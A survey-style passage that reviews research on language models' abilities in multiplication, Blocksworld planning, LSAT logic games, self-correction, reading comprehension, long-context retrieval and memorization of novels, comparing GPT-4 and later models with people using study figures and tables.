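Results like these led some people to expect a permanent barrier. As late as January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* described the results as "suggesting a hard limit" to what language models could do.

Experiments with much smaller models give reason to doubt this. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 100% on all four sizes of multiplication problem after training on written steps. GPT-4 scored between 0% and 77% on the same sizes. GPT-4's failure therefore can't come from the basic design the two models share.

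Models don't always need to write out their steps. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), GPT-2 Medium got 2% of five-digit multiplication problems right when trained to answer directly, and 96% when trained to do the intermediate work internally, without writing any steps.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a model trained in a similar way and found that it had learned to store partial products and retrieve them later, which standard training doesn't encourage. (Transformers are the type of network behind GPT-4 and most other language models.) According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with 2 to 12 layers all scored below 1% at multiplying four-digit numbers after standard training. One addition to the training raised the two-layer model's score to 99%.

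*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes models' difficulty with multiplication to how the problem is presented to them. In a line of text, digits that belong together can be far apart. When the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. That network can't do anything else, so the result is little guide to what a general model should manage, but it shows that multiplication isn't inherently hard for a network to learn.

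Later chatbots improved in stages. Computer scientist Yuntian Deng told the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. In June 2026 an informal test, *LLM Mental Math*, included problems as large as 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35. No model had solved the largest problem in May 2025, but that result proves little because a rounding error had made the answer key for that problem wrong.

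### Planning in Blocksworld

Long multiplication has a fixed procedure. In planning, the solver also has to choose the steps. Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, involves colored blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one of them. *PlanBench* (2022) gives the rules: you can pick up a block only if your hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block, and you can place it on the table or on another clear block. Suppose that the blue block is on the orange one and the goal is to have orange on blue. The plan has four steps:

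1. Take the blue block off the orange one.
2. Put the blue block on the table.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack it on the blue one.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks, and a program checked every plan. GPT-4 solved 210 (35%) with no solved example in the prompt, 206 (34%) with one, and 214 (36%) with an example that tracked the state of the blocks after each move. The researchers also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. The sample is small, but the whole 95% confidence interval, roughly 66% to 90%, is far above GPT-4's scores.

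Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the problems by changing the names and keeping the rules. "Pick up" became "attack", and "unstack" became "feast". The names don't affect a conventional planning program, but the number of problems GPT-4 solved fell from 210 to one. It solved 26 when given a solved example and 54 when given the state-tracking example. When random strings replaced the names, it solved none without an example and 12 with one.

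The researchers concluded that GPT-4 relied on familiar words and patterns. Much of its success clearly depended on knowing what blocks and stacks are. But nobody gave the disguised problems to people, so the results don't show how much worse GPT-4 did on them than people would.

GPT-4 did much better on the ordinary problems when an outside program checked its plans. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed, had a program point out the errors in each plan, and let GPT-4 try again up to 15 times. It solved 41 of the 50, after an average of 3.7 rounds of feedback. If it had done as well on all the ordinary problems it failed, its overall score on them would have been about 88%. It solved only 5 of the 50 disguised problems it retried. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 used the details of the feedback or just benefited from more attempts, because it never got extra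 attempts without the details.

### Reasoning models on planning

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave it the same 600 problems, and it solved 97.8% of them and 52.8% of the versions with misleading names. It did this by writing many more intermediate steps, most of them hidden from the user, and it cost about 23 times as much per problem as GPT-4.

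The original problems needed at most 16 steps. On 110 longer problems, which needed 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview's success rate fell to 24%. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the rate would have fallen only to 64%, even if every short problem had needed just 2 steps and every long one 40. The individual steps must therefore have become harder, probably because the model had to keep track of up to 20 blocks.

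By 2025, models could handle much longer plans. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with as many as 477 blocks. The models had to work without tools. The table compares Blocksworld results from the two sets of problems, and the last row gives the results of a conventional planning program.

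| Solver | Problems | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600, with 3–5 blocks | 35% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 600, with 3–5 blocks | 98% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45, with up to 477 blocks | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 45, with up to 477 blocks | 47% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45, with up to 477 blocks | 76% | 69% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 45, with up to 477 blocks | 64% | 64% |

Across all eight kinds of problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, and Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planning programs, solved 234. But Gemini was well behind on some kinds, such as planning routes for planetary rovers, and the planning programs typically needed only seconds on a single processor core.

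One of GPT-5's valid plans, for an elevator problem, had 1,729 steps. A model that got each step right 99% of the time and never recovered from an error would have had about a 1 in 35 million chance of writing it. Plans like this can be repetitive, which makes the steps easier, but the old argument that compounding errors limit models to a few dozen steps clearly no longer held in practice.

Random names still lowered the models' scores, though far less than in 2023. Gemini solved 231 problems, down from 245. In its written reasoning, it often identified a disguised problem from its structure, so earlier exposure to the problems may have helped. But on the four kinds of problem that it never identified, it solved only seven fewer in all. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also reports that Gemini models found plans close to the shortest possible,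 even for disguised problems.

Corrêa and colleagues attributed the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to training for reasoning. This is plausible, though the models differ in other ways. Gemini used many more tokens on disguised problems than ordinary ones and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit, so how much working a model can do still matters.

### LSAT logic games

Logic games were a section of the LSAT until August 2024. Test takers got a situation and a set of rules, for example about which cookbooks a publisher could release in the same season, and had to work out what must, could or cannot be true. They had to keep every rule in mind at once.

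*Lost in the Logic* (Malik, 2024), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, collected 413 questions from 18 published tests. Its "GPT-4" is gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Malik asked each question five times, with the right answer in a different position each time. The model scored 30.0% with a plain prompt, 33.0% when told to think step by step, and 28.3% with a worked example. Guessing would score 20%. Even on the easiest questions, the model's best score was 39.1%.

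A model can do well on an exam overall despite a weak section, so this finding could be consistent with OpenAI's LSAT result, in which GPT-4 got 76 of 100 questions right. Only about 23 of the questions on a test are logic games. If GPT-4 got a third of those right, it could still have reached 76 by getting about 89% of the others right. This is only a rough reconstruction, because the model version and the prompts also differed.

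Malik read the model's explanations for 20 questions about sorting things into two groups, and counted several kinds of mistake with rules of the form "if A, then B":

| Mistake | What the model did | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the rule | Concluded "if B, then A" | 3 |
| Negating both parts | Concluded "if not A, then not B" | 2 |
| Missing the contrapositive | Failed to use "if not B, then not A" | 2 |
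| Ignoring the condition | Concluded B without establishing A | 1 |
| Non sequitur | Drew a conclusion unrelated to the rule | 2 |

In one game, for example, if Wong was on a team, Myers and Yoder had to be on it too. The model worked out that Wong could not be on the team and wrongly concluded that Myers couldn't be either. It also had trouble with all three questions that depended on the size of a group. But it handled "either but not both" well and rarely broke a rule when applying it in the direction it was stated. It seems to have been able to use the basic rules of logic, but not reliably, as Arkoudas's transcripts also suggested.

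On 43 of these two-group questions, the model got 19 right at first. Malik told it which answers were wrong, asked it to find the mistakes, and let it try again. It corrected 11 of the other 24, for a total of 30 (70%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have corrected about six, so the model probably did find some of its mistakes. But a person taking the exam isn't told which answers to change.

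### Self-correction

The ability to improve answers without such help matters a great deal for long problems, where errors compound unless the model corrects them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this ability with three prompts, which asked GPT-4 to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review. GPT-4 could go through two rounds of this.

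The researchers ran the test in two ways. In one, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as GPT-4 had the right answer. In the other, GPT-4 kept or changed its answer without help from the key. They sampled 200 questions each from GSM-8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Test | First answer | With the answer key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
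|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 improved on all three tests with the answer key, but two rounds of review without it lowered every score. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance (2 points on CommonSenseQA is four questions), but nothing suggests that review without the key helped. GPT-4 Turbo also did slightly worse after review with each of three differently worded prompts.

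Earlier studies, including the one that introduced Reflexion (the method Malik adapted), had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues pointed out that these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising an answer. A right answer could therefore never turn into a wrong one, so the score could not fall.

Blind guessing would also look like self-correction under these conditions. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so if GPT-4 had guessed among the options it hadn't tried, two more attempts would have raised its score from 82% to about 91%, more than the 85.5% it reached by reviewing its answers.

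Huang and colleagues found other flaws in earlier work. Some studies compared methods that used many answers with a single answer. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM-8K problems, they reached 83.0% using nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Another study left important instructions out of the first prompt and put them in the review prompt. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the first answers were better than the revised ones.

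Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, looked more closely at why self-review fails. They used 100 graph-coloring problems, in which no two joined points may share a color. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, since you only have to look at each joined pair. GPT-4 got these results:

| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| One answer | 16% |
| GPT-4 reviews its own answers, up to 15 rounds | 1% |
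| A correct program reviews the answers, up to 15 rounds | about 40% |
| 15 separate answers, with a program picking out any correct one | 40% |

GPT-4 produced a correct coloring at some point in 40 of the 100 self-review runs, but it never recognized one. In 39 of those cases it made up an error, often claiming that two unconnected points of the same color were joined, and then gave a worse answer. It failed as a checker mainly because it rejected nearly everything; in a separate test, it approved only 2 of 100 correct colorings.

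The content of the feedback made little difference. GPT-4 did about as well when the program's feedback was only to try again as when it listed every error, and 15 unconnected attempts did just as well. The improvement came from the extra attempts, though these helped less than one might expect because GPT-4 kept failing on the same graphs. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 93% of the problems, rather than the actual 40%.

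Reasoning models became much better at finding solutions. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, solved 96% of a related set of 220 graph-coloring problems, compared with 16% for GPT-4. Like logic games, these problems require satisfying many rules at once, so GPT-4's low scores on such puzzles were not a fixed limit of language models.

The same study suggests that o1 still judged its own work poorly. On the long Blocksworld problems that o1-preview had mostly failed, feedback from a checking program raised its success rate from 24% to 98%. A model that could find its own mistakes as reliably as the program did would have gained much less. When the researchers gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized only 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. The newer models wrote their long plans without an outside checker, so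 they must make fewer mistakes, catch more of them, or both, though which of these is true can't be determined from their final scores.

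## Understanding a short passage

GPT-4 may have failed some word problems because it misread them, not because its logic was faulty. Reading comprehension tests check for this by asking questions about a paragraph or a short story. GPT-4 did well on most of them, often better than the average human test-taker. It did worse on passages where general knowledge didn't help, and it wrote poor essays about literature.

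### Reading scores on the exams

Five of the exams that OpenAI used depend heavily on reading:

| Exam | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-3.5 percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Reading and Writing | 710/800 | 93rd | 670/800 | 87th |
| GRE Verbal | 169/170 | 99th | 154/170 | 63rd |
| LSAT | 163 | 88th | 149 | 40th |
| AP English Language | 2/5 | 14th–44th | 2/5 | 14th–44th |
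| AP English Literature | 2/5 | 8th–22nd | 2/5 | 8th–22nd |

None of these scores measures reading alone. The SAT score also covers grammar and editing, about half of the GRE Verbal questions test vocabulary, and the LSAT still included logic games. The reading portion of the SAT comes closest to a pure reading test, and GPT-4 got 47 of its 52 questions right. The GRE score may be slightly high, since OpenAI also tested GPT-4 without image input and it scored 165, about four fewer right answers.

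The two AP English exams are the exception to these good results. The Literature exam is about poems, plays and fiction, and the Language exam is about nonfiction and how writers argue. GPT-4 got the second-lowest grade on both, the same as GPT-3.5. Its results on the two parts of each exam were:

| Exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 40 of 55 (72.7%) | 38.9% |
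| AP English Language | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 52.8% |

Essays count for 55% of the total on these exams, so GPT-4 earned about 54% of the points in Literature and 53% in Language, though the split between essay points and other points differed.

On the Literature exam, GPT-4 lost most of its points on the essays. It earned 95% of the points for written answers in AP US History and 91% in AP World History, so its weakness was in writing about literature, which also depends on reading. A student who misses the irony in a poem will probably write a weak essay about it, however good the prose. The sample essay in the prompt may also have contributed, because it came from the GRE and argued a general point instead of analyzing a literary text.

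On the Language exam, GPT-4 did no better on the multiple-choice questions than on the essays, so weak writing can't fully explain its result. Nearly half of the multiple-choice questions on the current exam ask how to improve a draft, and OpenAI didn't report whether GPT-4's mistakes were on those questions or the others. Unfamiliarity with the questions probably doesn't explain the result, since OpenAI found text from most of the questions on both exams in the training data.

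### Reading and arithmetic in DROP

DROP combines reading with arithmetic. It was the only benchmark in OpenAI's report on which GPT-4 trailed a specialized system. For example, a passage might say that Smith kicked field goals of 23, 41 and 38 yards, and that Jones, on the other team, kicked one of 50 yards. If the question asks for the difference between Smith's longest and shortest field goals, the reader has to ignore Jones's kick and subtract 23 from 41 to get 18 yards.

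Under DROP's F1 scoring, an answer that partly matches the reference earns partial credit. If the question is who kicked the longest field goal and the reference answer is "Adam Jones", the answer "Jones" scores 67 out of 100. Numbers get no partial credit, so answering 17 instead of 18 scores zero.

GPT-4's base model scored 80.9, compared with 64.1 for GPT-3.5 and 70.8 for the best earlier general-purpose language model. The best specialized system, a network designed for numerical reasoning about text, scored 88.4, and human experts scored 96.4.

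Some of the points GPT-4 lost may have been for arithmetic or wording, so it didn't necessarily misread a fifth of the paragraphs. The specialized system had trained on DROP and could learn how the reference answers were worded, while GPT-4 saw only three solved examples. OpenAI mentions a chain of thought for the math problems in GSM-8K but not for DROP, so GPT-4 probably had to answer without writing out the calculation. Leaked questions don't seem to have raised its score, because in a sample of DROP questions it scored 82.5 overall and 82.8 on the clean ones.

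### Logical reading

Some reading tests ask what follows from a passage. Two of the best known are ReClor, which has questions about arguments from the LSAT and similar exams, and LogiQA, which comes from the Chinese civil service exam. One question of this type describes a seminar with 18 participants:

- At least five of the young teachers are female.
- At least six of the female teachers are past middle age.
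- At least seven of the young women are teachers.

The statements imply that there are at least 13 female teachers. The first and third both describe young women who teach, so there are at least seven of them and at least six older ones. A reader who thinks the statements describe three separate groups will count 18.

Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) combined these tests with others into *GLoRE*, a collection of 12 datasets, and gave it to GPT-4 without solved examples. They later tested reasoning models too, including QwQ-32B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

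| Test | Source | GPT-4 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | LSAT and similar exams | 87.20% | 93.76% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | Older Chinese civil service exams | 72.25% | 85.70% |
| LogiQA22 | 2022 Chinese civil service exams | 58.49% | 86.30% |

GPT-4 beat the human average of 63% on ReClor but fell short of the human average of 86% on LogiQA 2.0. People found ReClor harder, though the two groups of people may not have been equally able. The ReClor result also needs some caution because Liu and colleagues had to use the part of the dataset with published answers, which had been public since 2020, before GPT-4's training cutoff.

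The drop of almost 14 points on the 2022 exam is far too large to be chance, since each set has more than a thousand questions. GPT-4 may have remembered some of the older questions, or the newer ones may have been harder. QwQ-32B did equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence that they were equally hard, because the model came out in 2025 and the 2022 exam may have been in its training data. Liu and colleagues concluded that language models are sensitive to the data they are tested on and may rely on superficial features.

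GPT-4 also did badly on some much shorter texts. The HELP dataset tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another when a word is made more general or more specific. "Every dog barked" implies that every small dog barked, but "some dog barked" does not imply that some small dog did. GPT-4 got 46.0% of these questions right, while guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Someone who can follow an LSAT argument would not usually find them so hard. But the best later model that Liu and colleagues tested reached only 63.7%, so the labels themselves may be part of the difficulty.

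GPT-4's average across the whole collection rose from 66.3% to 75.8% when the prompt included five solved examples. Liu and colleagues attributed this gain to statistical adaptation rather than true reasoning. The result alone doesn't show that, because examples also help a person learn what a test means by a label such as "neutral".

Reasoning models do better even on the harder exam questions. QwQ-32B scored 92.35% on AR-LSAT, a set of LSAT logic games on which a version of GPT-4 Turbo had done very badly (*Problems that need many steps*). *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) then introduced LogiEval, a benchmark of 6,235 questions from seven kinds of exam. Seven reasoning models from 2025 each scored between 78% and 82% on it overall.

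The models' results varied greatly by type of question. On four-option questions about arguments, similar to those in ReClor, the models scored from 81.2% to 89.9%, and human test-takers averaged 85.2%. On syllogisms, where the task is to decide what follows from statements such as "all A are B" and "no B are C", the models scored from 52% to 73%. They averaged only 38% on a harder subset, but the researchers had selected those questions because a smaller model failed them. That selection made a low average likely, so the average is weak evidence of how common such questions are.

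### Whether common sense can replace logic

Realistic passages are imperfect tests of logic because a reader can sometimes find the answer without working through the argument. Suppose a passage cites a fall in accidents as evidence that new bicycle lanes made a city safer, and the reader must choose the fact that would weaken this argument. One option is that far fewer people cycled that year. Anyone who knows a little about traffic might choose it at once.

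*DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection by telling GPT-3.5 to answer without any logical reasoning. Its score rose slightly, from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0. This fits the objection, since a model that needed logic to answer these questions should have done worse without it. But the evidence is weak, because the gains are small enough to be chance, nobody can tell whether the model followed the instruction, and GPT-4 might have behaved differently.

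Chung and colleagues wrote a new test on which common sense should be useless. They built each question in four steps:

1. A program combines a few rules of logic, such as "if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A".
2. A logic solver works out which conclusions follow.
3. The program replaces the letters with unrelated everyday sentences.
4. GPT-3.5 corrects the grammar, and people check its changes in the questions used for testing.

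The result might be a premise such as "If the woman is slicing an onion, two dogs are on the beach". It follows that if there are not two dogs on the beach, the woman is not slicing an onion. Nothing a reader knows about dogs or onions makes that conclusion more or less likely.

The researchers also wanted to give less credit for lucky guesses. They asked each question four times with the four options in a different order, and scored the set of answers with this formula:

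score = (c / 4) × (1 + Σ p log₄ p)

Here c is the number of right answers, and p is the share of the four answers that went to each option. The second factor is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it spreads its answers evenly. If the model picks the correct option twice and two wrong options once each, the first factor is 1/2 and the second is 1/4. The model then scores 0.125, compared with 0.5 under ordinary accuracy.

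GPT-4 Turbo got 32.2% of the questions right in their original order, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It got 12.3% right in all four orders, compared with less than 1% expected from guessing. Its average score on the new formula was 22.1%.

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose about 7 points, to 39.1%, when the questions used letters instead of sentences. The strange prose therefore accounts for some of its errors, but the model still got most of the questions wrong without the prose.

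Four graduate students in computer science averaged 86.7% on 60 of the questions. Chung and colleagues had first checked that the students could solve similar problems in symbols, so they were not typical readers. The prompt may also have lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by asking for an answer in a fixed form, which could make it less likely to write out its steps. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 51.3%, but on only 40 questions, and most of the other models scored lower on those than on the full set.

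### Questions about stories and school texts

Researchers have also compared GPT-4 with people on more ordinary reading, using the PISA tests for 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the average student in reading. GPT-4 answered 85% of the reading questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 73%, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. But in mathematics, GPT-4 solved only 40% of the tasks, compared with 51% for students.

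*Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani, 2024) used a test of story comprehension designed for people with brain injuries. The publisher keeps the stories private because it is a medical test, so GPT-4 had probably not seen most of them. Each story is about 200 words long and has eight yes-or-no questions, half about things the story states and half about things it only implies.

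In one story, some neighbors are holding a garage sale when a man drives up in an old truck and asks for a lumpy mattress. He explains that his father-in-law is coming to visit and he doesn't want him to be too comfortable. The questions cover both stated details, such as whether the man was driving a car, and implied ones, such as whether he was married.

The researchers gave GPT-4 eleven stories, once each, and compared its 88 answers with those of 40 adults from an earlier study. GPT-4 never gave a clearly wrong answer, but six times it hedged, for example by answering "not mentioned". Shultz and colleagues gave these answers half a point, and also reported the overall result with no points for them. All six were on questions about implied information, so the choice affects that row most:

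| Questions | People | GPT-4, half a point per hedge | GPT-4, no points per hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated information | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implied information | 90.5% | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| All | 93.1% | 96.6% | 93.2% |

GPT-4 scored slightly higher than people on questions about implied information under one rule and slightly lower under the other. Neither difference is statistically significant, and 88 answers are too few to rule out a gap of several points. The result is consistent with GPT-4 reading simple stories about as well as an average adult.

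The people heard each story and answered from memory, while GPT-4 had the text in its prompt, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Some of the people's mistakes were probably memory lapses.

GPT-4 could also answer correctly while missing an inference. Asked whether it was cold on the day of the garage sale, it correctly answered no, but added that the story gave no information about the temperature, even though the iced tea and the shady spot suggested warm weather. It gave good reasons for other answers. For example, it inferred that the man was married because he mentioned a father-in-law.

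When the researchers asked GPT-4 to summarize each story and include the main ideas a reader must infer, it listed 54 inferences beyond those the questions tested, about five per story. Nobody gave people the same task, so it is unclear whether people would have listed more or fewer.

Shultz and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to answer 14 questions from an LSAT practice test and justify its answers. It got all of them right. In one passage about seventeenth-century tulip bulb prices, an economist argues that a very high price for a new bulb could be reasonable, because the buyer could grow and sell millions of cheap bulbs from it. GPT-4 had to pick who was most like a buyer who paid a high price for a bulb and then sold one of the same variety for much less. It chose a publisher who pays a great deal for a novel and sells copies cheaply, and explained that both make many inexpensive copies of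 a costly original.

That explanation identifies the feature that makes the analogy work. One of the wrong options, about an art dealer who sells a painting at a loss, shares only the fall in price. However, the practice test was available online with explanations of the answers, so GPT-4 may have seen it.

### Who did what to whom

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. They wrote 40 very short texts with common verbs and no pronouns or negatives. One was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". The question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, and the correct answer is yes.

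The researchers asked seven chatbots each question six times, three times with no limit on length and three times with a request for a one-word answer. They also tested 400 people. As a group, the chatbots did no better than chance. ChatGPT running GPT-4 was clearly the best, with 83% of its answers correct. Under the researchers' statistical model, a typical person had about a 96% chance of answering a typical question correctly.

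The conclusion that the models performed at chance therefore doesn't apply to GPT-4. But 83% is a poor score on sentences this simple, especially since the scoring was lenient. In the unrestricted setting, the researchers accepted any reply without a clear error, even if it didn't answer the question directly. In the one-word setting, they ignored anything after the first relevant piece of information.

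Half of the questions are less clear than they look, because the reader has to assume that whatever the text leaves out did not happen. One text reads "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, but the text doesn't rule out that she was, and Dentella and colleagues acknowledged that some people think of a kiss as mutual and answer yes.

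The study also emphasized that the models changed their answers when asked again. If a model has the same independent chance p of being right each time, the chance that three answers to a yes-or-no question agree is

P(all three agree) = p³ + (1 − p)³

At 83% accuracy, the formula gives about 58%. GPT-4's actual rate was higher, between 66% and 83%, the rates for the least and most stable of the seven models. At 96% accuracy, the formula gives 88%, and the study's estimate for a typical person is about 91%. The instability therefore looks like a consequence of GPT-4's lower accuracy, not a separate fault. Users are still affected, because they may get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next.

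Dentella and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the best human participants, noting that 51 of the 400 made no mistakes. This is a much harder standard than the average reader, and we should expect some perfect scores among so many people.

*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* revisited the study and reached the opposite conclusion, that the models understood such statements at least as well as people. It argues that researchers should distinguish tests of idealized logic from tests of language as people use it, since human comprehension is also limited and prone to error. It adds that how a study displays its questions and collects answers can change the result.

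Judging whether a sentence is grammatical is related to understanding it, but not the same. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, GPT-4 judged correctly 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. It was better than people at accepting grammatical sentences but worse at rejecting ungrammatical ones, a weakness that its average score doesn't show.

### Why the verdicts differ

The two most detailed comparisons with people used very different methods:

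| | Shultz and colleagues | Dentella and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 11 stories of about 200 words | 40 texts of one or two sentences |
| People | 40 adults, who heard the stories | 400 adults, who read the texts on a screen |
| Times GPT-4 answered each question | 1 | 6 |
| People's accuracy | 93% | about 96% |
| GPT-4's accuracy | 93% or 97% | 83% |

People did about equally well in both studies, so most of the disagreement comes from GPT-4's lower score on the short texts. Strict grading can't explain that score, because Dentella and colleagues graded more leniently than the other study did. Nor can asking each question six times, which gives a better estimate of accuracy but doesn't lower it on average.

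The texts themselves are a more likely reason, because a story gives a reader many clues that point the same way. Someone who misses the words "no-good" can still tell from the lumpy mattress that the man dislikes his father-in-law. In the short texts, it is just as plausible that Mary deceived Lucy as that Lucy deceived Mary, and only the grammar shows which is right. DivLogicEval removed the same kind of clues from logic problems, and GPT-4 Turbo did badly on those too. This also fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 did better when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

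Each team drew a broader conclusion than its experiment supports. Dentella and colleagues inferred that language models lack a real understanding of language, but GPT-4's score of 83% is hard to explain if it has none. Shultz and colleagues inferred that GPT-4 can far exceed people on difficult texts. They relied mainly on its SAT, GRE and LSAT percentiles. For the LSAT, they used the 97th percentile, which was based only on the clean questions, instead of the published 88th. They left out the two AP English exams, on which most students did better than GPT-4.

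## Reading long documents and whole books

A good score on short passages is weak evidence that a model can read a novel. In a long text, the pieces of evidence needed to answer a question may be hundreds of pages apart. In Kristen Perrin's mystery *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, for example, scenes from 1966 leave open which of two men fathered Emily's child. Late in the book, one of them tells a young woman in the present day that he is her grandfather. The text may also be too long for the model to take in, and if the book is famous, the model may know the plot without reading it.

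The first GPT-4 could not read a whole novel at once. GPT-4 Turbo could, but when tested on recent novels it did only moderately better than guessing, while people who had read them made very few mistakes.

### Which books fit

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues counted the tokens in 67 books, mostly recent novels, for *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024). The books averaged 127,324 tokens, more than 15 times the first GPT-4's standard context window.

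| Book | Tokens | Multiple of GPT-4's 8,192-token window | Fits in GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Time Next Year* (the shortest) | 49,156 | 6 | Yes |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 61,689 | 7.5 | Yes |
| *Anne of Green Gables* | 129,908 | 16 | No |
| *Little Women* | 235,118 | 29 | No |
| *The Eye of the Bedlam Bride* (the longest) | 336,288 | 41 | No |

Even the larger version of the first GPT-4 could take in only 32,768 tokens at once, two-thirds of the shortest book. To test GPT-4 on books, researchers therefore had to use GPT-4 Turbo or a later model, or split the text and show the model one part at a time.

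### Where the answer is in the text

Models can have trouble even with a text that fits easily within their input limit. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether the position of the answer matters. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and collected 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages for each. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were on related subjects. They then moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list. A model that uses all of its input equally well should get the same score each time.

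GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. With 20 passages, its results were:

| Position of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |

Moving the answer from the first passage to the tenth lowered the model's score by 22 points. It then did slightly worse than the 56.1% it scored with no passages, when it had to rely on what it had learned in training. The 20 passages together averaged about 3,000 tokens, or roughly five pages, so a text doesn't have to be very long for this to happen.

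There is less evidence on GPT-4. A full test would have cost more than $6,000, so Liu and colleagues gave the 8,192-token version only 500 of the questions, with 20 passages each. It was more accurate than any other model they tested, but it also did best when the answer was in the first or last passage and worse when it was in the middle. They published this result as a graph without exact figures, and the 22-point drop is for GPT-3.5 Turbo, not GPT-4.

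Where the question appears in the prompt can also matter. In a second experiment, which did not include GPT-4, models had to look up a random code in a list and return the code paired with it. With 300 pairs, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a larger window scored 45.6% at the worst position when the prompt gave the code only after the list, and 100% when the prompt also gave it before the list. These models process text in order, so a question at the end can't affect how they process the text before it. But repeating the question made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, so this can't be the whole explanation.

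Later tests found a different pattern. *HELMET* (2024) varied the position of the answer in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

### Novels that GPT-4 already knew

Famous novels are a poor test of reading because a model may have memorized parts of them. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of memorization in 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each book, choosing passages that contained one character's name and no other names. They removed the name and asked the model to supply it.

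In one passage, a man and his family go to their farm after heavy rain to plant yams. GPT-4 correctly named him as Okonkwo, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. The passages contain almost no clues to the names. One of the researchers tried the test using only the text of each passage and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would score 0.6%.

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
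|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *The Scarlet Letter* | 74% | 29% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% | 13% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% |

These are among GPT-4's highest scores. It averaged 24% on novels from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3% on bestsellers and 2% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. Among books published before 1928, it usually scored higher on those with more copies on the web.

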